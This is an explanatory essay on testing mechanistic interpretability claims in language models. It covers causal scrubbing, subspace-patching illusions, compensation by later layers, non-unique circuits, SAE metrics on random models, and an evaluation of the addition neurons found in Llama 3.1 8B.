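A good way to test what a neuron reads is to remove whatever is thought to supply its read direction, such as one attention head's output, and check whether the neuron's activation falls. Removing the read direction itself from the neuron's input is a weaker test, because the pre-activation is by definition a dot product with that direction and will always change.

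Random controls are necessary because any large change to the residual stream can disrupt a model. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with a given feature. Adding a vector of length 10 along the feature raises its value by 10, while a random vector of that length changes it by about 0.16. If both vectors change the model's answer equally often, the effect probably comes from the size of the change rather than from the feature. For a set of neurons, a random set from the same layer is a more demanding control if its activations are similar.

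The words "little" and "about" in the table have no general threshold. A researcher can make the test stricter by stating the expected effect size before measuring it.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) tests many of these predictions with one procedure. The researcher draws the hypothesized computation as a small diagram and matches each step to a part of the model. The procedure then replaces activations in every way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true.

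Suppose the hypothesis is that one head moves the subject's number to the last token, where certain neurons read it and favour the right verb. Then only the number matters in the head's output. On "The secretary near the cars", that output could just as well come from "The boy behind the trees", since both subjects are singular. Anything outside the hypothesis could come from a random sentence. The algorithm makes such replacements throughout the model:

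1. Choose a reference text at random.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part named in the hypothesis, choose a random text that agrees with the reference text on the property this part supposedly represents.
3. For inputs that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from an unrelated random text.
4. Continue back to the embeddings, compute the output, and average the loss over many reference texts.

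A common score is the share of the model's performance that survives:

performance recovered = (chance loss − scrubbed loss) / (chance loss − original loss)

Circuit faithfulness tests whether the named parts are enough to produce the behaviour. Causal scrubbing also tests what those parts represent. If the head carried the subject's identity and later neurons depended on it, keeping the head intact would preserve the behaviour, but swapping in "boy" would damage it.

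The replacement activations come from other texts, as in resample ablation, so each component's values stay in their usual range but no longer depend on the current text.

One test of the method used a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis described what each of three attention heads computed. Two versions that specified only part of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of the performance. The full version recovered 72%, with up to 51 different inputs supplying activations for one output. The more specific hypothesis had more ways to be wrong, so its lower score doesn't make it a worse explanation.

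In induction, a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" the next time it sees "A". The standard simple account of how a two-layer model without MLPs does this recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised account, which allowed the induction head to match three consecutive tokens and included some extra paths, recovered 86%. The low first score was useful because it showed that the simple account left out much of what the heads were doing.

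A high score is less conclusive because, if two properties always occur together in the dataset, the procedure can't show which one a component represents. The procedure also requires values to match exactly, which is awkward for a continuous feature such as position in a line.

The scrambling can even raise the scores of some false hypotheses. Suppose two noisy terms each have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. Their sum has variance 4, but this falls to 2 if the procedure samples the terms from unrelated texts. A hypothesis that wrongly treats the terms as independent may then score well because the scrubbed model has less noise. A false hypothesis can also score well if it leaves out a component that suppresses the behaviour.

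Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the main contribution was negative results, which led the group to stop working on interpretability. He suspected that others rarely used the method because it takes effort and makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked well on several toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. Both comments are consistent with the method being sound, but neither gives much evidence that explanations of large models can pass it.

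### Patching a direction that the model wasn't using

Insertion tests can mislead when the researcher searches for the direction to insert. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction, or a subspace of several directions, so that swapping its value between two prompts changes the output in a chosen way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a swap can work through a path the model does not normally use.

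Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The network therefore returns x, and only the third value carries it to the output. The first has no effect. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't.

Patching the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network behaves as if its input had been 3, even though the patch does not change the third coordinate, which normally carries the input to the output. The first coordinate differs between the two runs, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second.

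In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Neuron activity can therefore vary along at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output, because the neurons' writes cancel.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention Mary and John and then break off just as John is giving something to someone. The next word should be "Mary", and the model has to track which name came first. They measured how much of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" a patch removed:

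| What they patched | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| All neuron activations in the layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| One DAS direction in those activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| One DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same stream direction after a similar correction | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer, so the MLP wasn't supplying the information that its learned direction seemed to carry. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after the correction, and further experiments supported its role. The illusion is therefore a reason to check learned directions but not to distrust all of them.

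In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation. The interpretation is open to argument partly because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the input. They respond that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

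A later check doesn't require deciding which pathway is dormant. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare patching a learned direction with patching the entire state that contains it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction in the MLP has an effect of 46.7% and the whole has an effect of −8%, then the remaining directions must contribute about −55%. Patching only the one direction appears to have a large effect because it leaves out everything that normally opposes it.

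The training objective can make an intervention's effect larger than that of changing the input. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the final state before the output with the state from a review of the opposite sentiment. This moved the model's answer exactly as far as changing the entire review did. Replacing only the component along one direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) moved it three times as far. They had trained that direction with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

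The comparison is useful for neurons as well, since patching one neuron alone leaves out any others that normally cancel its output.

### When later layers hide a real cause

Removal tests can also produce false negatives. Makelov and colleagues cite *The Hydra Effect* as evidence that ablating an earlier component can activate later components that are normally inactive on the task. The ablation then has little effect, even though the earlier component contributed to the output in the normal run.

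For example, suppose a neuron contributes 3 logits to the right answer. When the researcher sets the neuron to zero, a later head adds 2 logits that it didn't add before. The answer loses only 1 logit, so the neuron looks a third as important as it is. Rushing and Nanda found that normalization can also hide part of the loss.

Holding all later components at their recorded values separates the neuron's own contribution from the later head's compensation. If the answer's logit then drops by the full 3, the neuron did contribute and the head compensated for its removal. Removing both the neuron and the head should confirm this. A small drop in an ordinary ablation is good evidence that the model can produce the answer without the neuron, but weak evidence about whether the neuron produced the answer in the original run.

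Inserting a neuron's output where it was missing also helps, because it removes nothing that a backup component could replace. But a later layer may erase the inserted vector, so a failed insertion also requires checking the residual stream for the vector immediately after the write and again some layers later.

### Different circuits with the same score

Even faithfulness and completeness together may not identify a unique circuit. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to the input of a later unit, which turns on when the total reaches 3. Any three of the neurons can turn the unit on, and removing any three turns it off because the total falls to 2. All ten possible three-neuron circuits therefore get a perfect 1 on faithfulness and a perfect 0 on completeness. None contains an unnecessary neuron, since two alone would not turn the unit on.

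All five neurons contribute equally, but a researcher who finds one of these circuits might conclude that the two neurons outside it don't matter. The attributions immediately show that the contributions are equal, which is a good reason to report them for neurons outside the chosen circuit. Searching again from different starting points would also reveal the alternative circuits.

Published circuits can contain parts they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents formal tests for several published circuits, including a test of whether a circuit is minimal. Removing 20% of the connections from two of these circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The full and reduced circuits would therefore support somewhat different accounts of which connections matter, and their similar performance would give little basis for choosing between them.

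### Good scores on an untrained model

A feature can also have a convincing description without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. For some versions, they drew the weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

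One study sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. A judge then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to decide whether those tokens activate the feature. In many settings, descriptions from trained and random models scored similarly, as did the SAEs' reconstructions. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

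Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, which suggests that the judge was not guessing when scores were higher.

An SAE can find easily described features in a random transformer, probably because the transformer still treats the same token in much the same way each time. The SAE can find a feature for "apology", for example, even though the model has learned nothing about apologies. In trained models, features' activity was spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in random models features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

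As a control, researchers need to run the same procedure on a randomized copy of the model with weights of similar size, and report the scores for both models. Both runs should use the same SAE settings, description method and feature selection. Researchers could also remove features that respond to a single token and check whether the trained model still does better. Causal tests on a task provide stronger evidence because a random transformer can't do the task, but they don't show that a feature's label is accurate.

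### The 28 addition neurons in Llama

One of the most detailed neuron-level mechanisms is for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also tested weekdays, 24-hour times and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100. They concluded that the model first adds 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February.

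To find where this happens, they used DAS at the last token of each prompt. For months, weekdays and hours, they could swap either input just before the layer-18 MLP, with test accuracies of 93% to 99%. After the MLP, they could swap the result instead. For plain addition, swapping the result worked 96.6% of the time, but swapping either input worked only 62% to 64%. The evidence about what the MLP reads is therefore weaker for plain addition than for the other tasks.

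Patching the result from one task into another gave more specific evidence. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from a question about months into an addition problem produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. A direction that represented only "February" wouldn't explain why the model answered 14 to the addition problem.

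For weekdays, the researchers expected Monday to count as 1, but patched sums came out 4 too high, so they renumbered the days for the reverse test. For another experiment, they chose Saturday as 0 because it worked best. They acknowledge that they don't understand the model's numbering. Results obtained after such adjustments are weaker evidence than successful predictions.

To select neurons, they measured how much of each write direction d lies in the 16-dimensional result subspace for addition:

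write score = (length of the part of d in the subspace) / (length of d)

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye and kept the 28 neurons that scored above it, which is 0.2% of the layer. A random direction would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06, so these neurons are unusually well aligned. Still, a score of 0.4 means that only 16% of a write direction's squared length lies in the subspace.

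The 28 neurons have periodic activations, so one with a period of 10 fires for both 06:00 and 16:00. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to a plane in the residual stream that represents the sum with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector whose angle represents 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. In tasks other than plain addition, 17 of the 28 neurons tend to read one input with the gate direction and the other with the up direction, so multiplying the two readings combines the inputs.

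Feucht and colleagues then changed the neurons' activations and measured accuracy. The figures for weekdays, months and hours cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
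| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

The neurons clearly matter, and they are nearly sufficient for this layer's contribution. They don't account for the whole ability, because the model still answers half of the questions about hours without them. Neurons with longer periods may account for some of the rest. With only these 28 neurons active, most of the additional errors on plain addition involved large numbers.

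The remaining 24% accuracy on addition is harder to interpret without a measurement of accuracy with the entire layer-18 MLP set to zero. If that accuracy were also 24%, the 28 neurons would account for nearly everything the layer contributes. If it were close to chance, other neurons in the layer could produce about a quarter of the correct answers.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a specific prediction. It set to zero just two of the neurons, which have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. This shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which general damage to the model would be less likely to do.

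Rewording the questions usually gave similar results, but a question about a flight time was an exception. The unchanged model answered it correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 20.3% when only the 28 neurons were active in the layer and 23.0% when those 28 were set to zero. The layer's other neurons therefore matter about as much as the 28 for that wording.

### A second test with transcoder features

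*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested the same mechanism with learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the 0.4 threshold to the features of three transcoders for layer 18. In one public transcoder, this selected 87 features. They subtracted these features' contributions from the real MLP's output, so the original neurons kept running. Accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% they report for setting the 28 neurons to zero.

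Of the 87 features, 63 had write directions closely matching one of the 28 neurons. Removing only these 63 features lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training.

The numbers don't quite support that conclusion. Removing the 63 lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points and removing the 24 barely changes it, but removing all 87 lowers it by 64. If the 24 did nothing, removing them along with the 63 shouldn't lower accuracy any further. One possible explanation is that the correct answer usually scores well above the alternatives. Removing the 24 narrows that margin without changing the answer, unless removing the 63 has already made the margin small. The 24 may still be poor descriptions of anything in the model, but their contributions contain something the model uses for addition.

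This test confirms that the outputs near the 28 neurons' write directions matter, but it is only partly independent because the researchers selected features using the subspace that Feucht and colleagues had found with DAS.

### How the addition mechanism does on the criteria

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New texts | Similar activation patterns across four tasks | Met |
| Near misses | No test with the same numbers but no addition | Not tested |
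| Contributions add up | Combined outputs point roughly to the right sum in the plotted examples | Partly met |
| Drop on removal | Large drops and the expected parity errors, but no size predicted in advance | Partly met |
| Rise on insertion | Patching the result subspace transfers the sum; no equivalent test of the 28 neurons | Met for the subspace only |
| Random controls | No ablation of random neurons or directions | Not tested |
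| Little left after removal | 24% accuracy on addition and 51% on hours | Not met |
| Another baseline | Only zero and reversed signs, with no mean or resample ablation | Not tested |
| Another dataset | Similar results with most rewordings, but not all | Partly met |
| Another dictionary | A similar drop with transcoder features chosen from the same subspace | Partly met |
| Another seed | No repeat of the neuron selection with a new DAS run | Not tested |

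DAS with cross-entropy can exaggerate the importance of a subspace, but such illusions are less of a concern here because Feucht and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream and found the answer at the last token from about layer 18. The neuron ablations also tested existing units of the model, which DAS had only selected. If later layers compensated for the ablations, the 28 neurons may do more in a normal run than the drop in accuracy suggests.

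Ablation can show that neurons contribute to a task without establishing what they compute. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) explains arithmetic in Llama 3 8B through neurons that each apply a simple heuristic, and found that about 1% of the neurons in an MLP were enough for high faithfulness. A neuron that fires for 6 and 16 could be a heuristic for numbers ending in 6 or one part of a representation with a period of 10, and ablating it would have the same effect in either case. The evidence favours the periodic account because the neurons' write directions also form groups by period, and their outputs combine to represent the sum.

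The simplest missing experiment is to ablate many random sets of 28 layer-18 neurons, matched for activity on these prompts, and to repeat the original ablation with resampled activations. If the random sets barely affect accuracy, the case for these particular neurons becomes much stronger. To test what the neurons respond to, a researcher could change one addend in the input to the 28 neurons and leave the input to the rest of the model unchanged. If the mechanism is right, the neurons' combined output should shift to match the new sum in each period.
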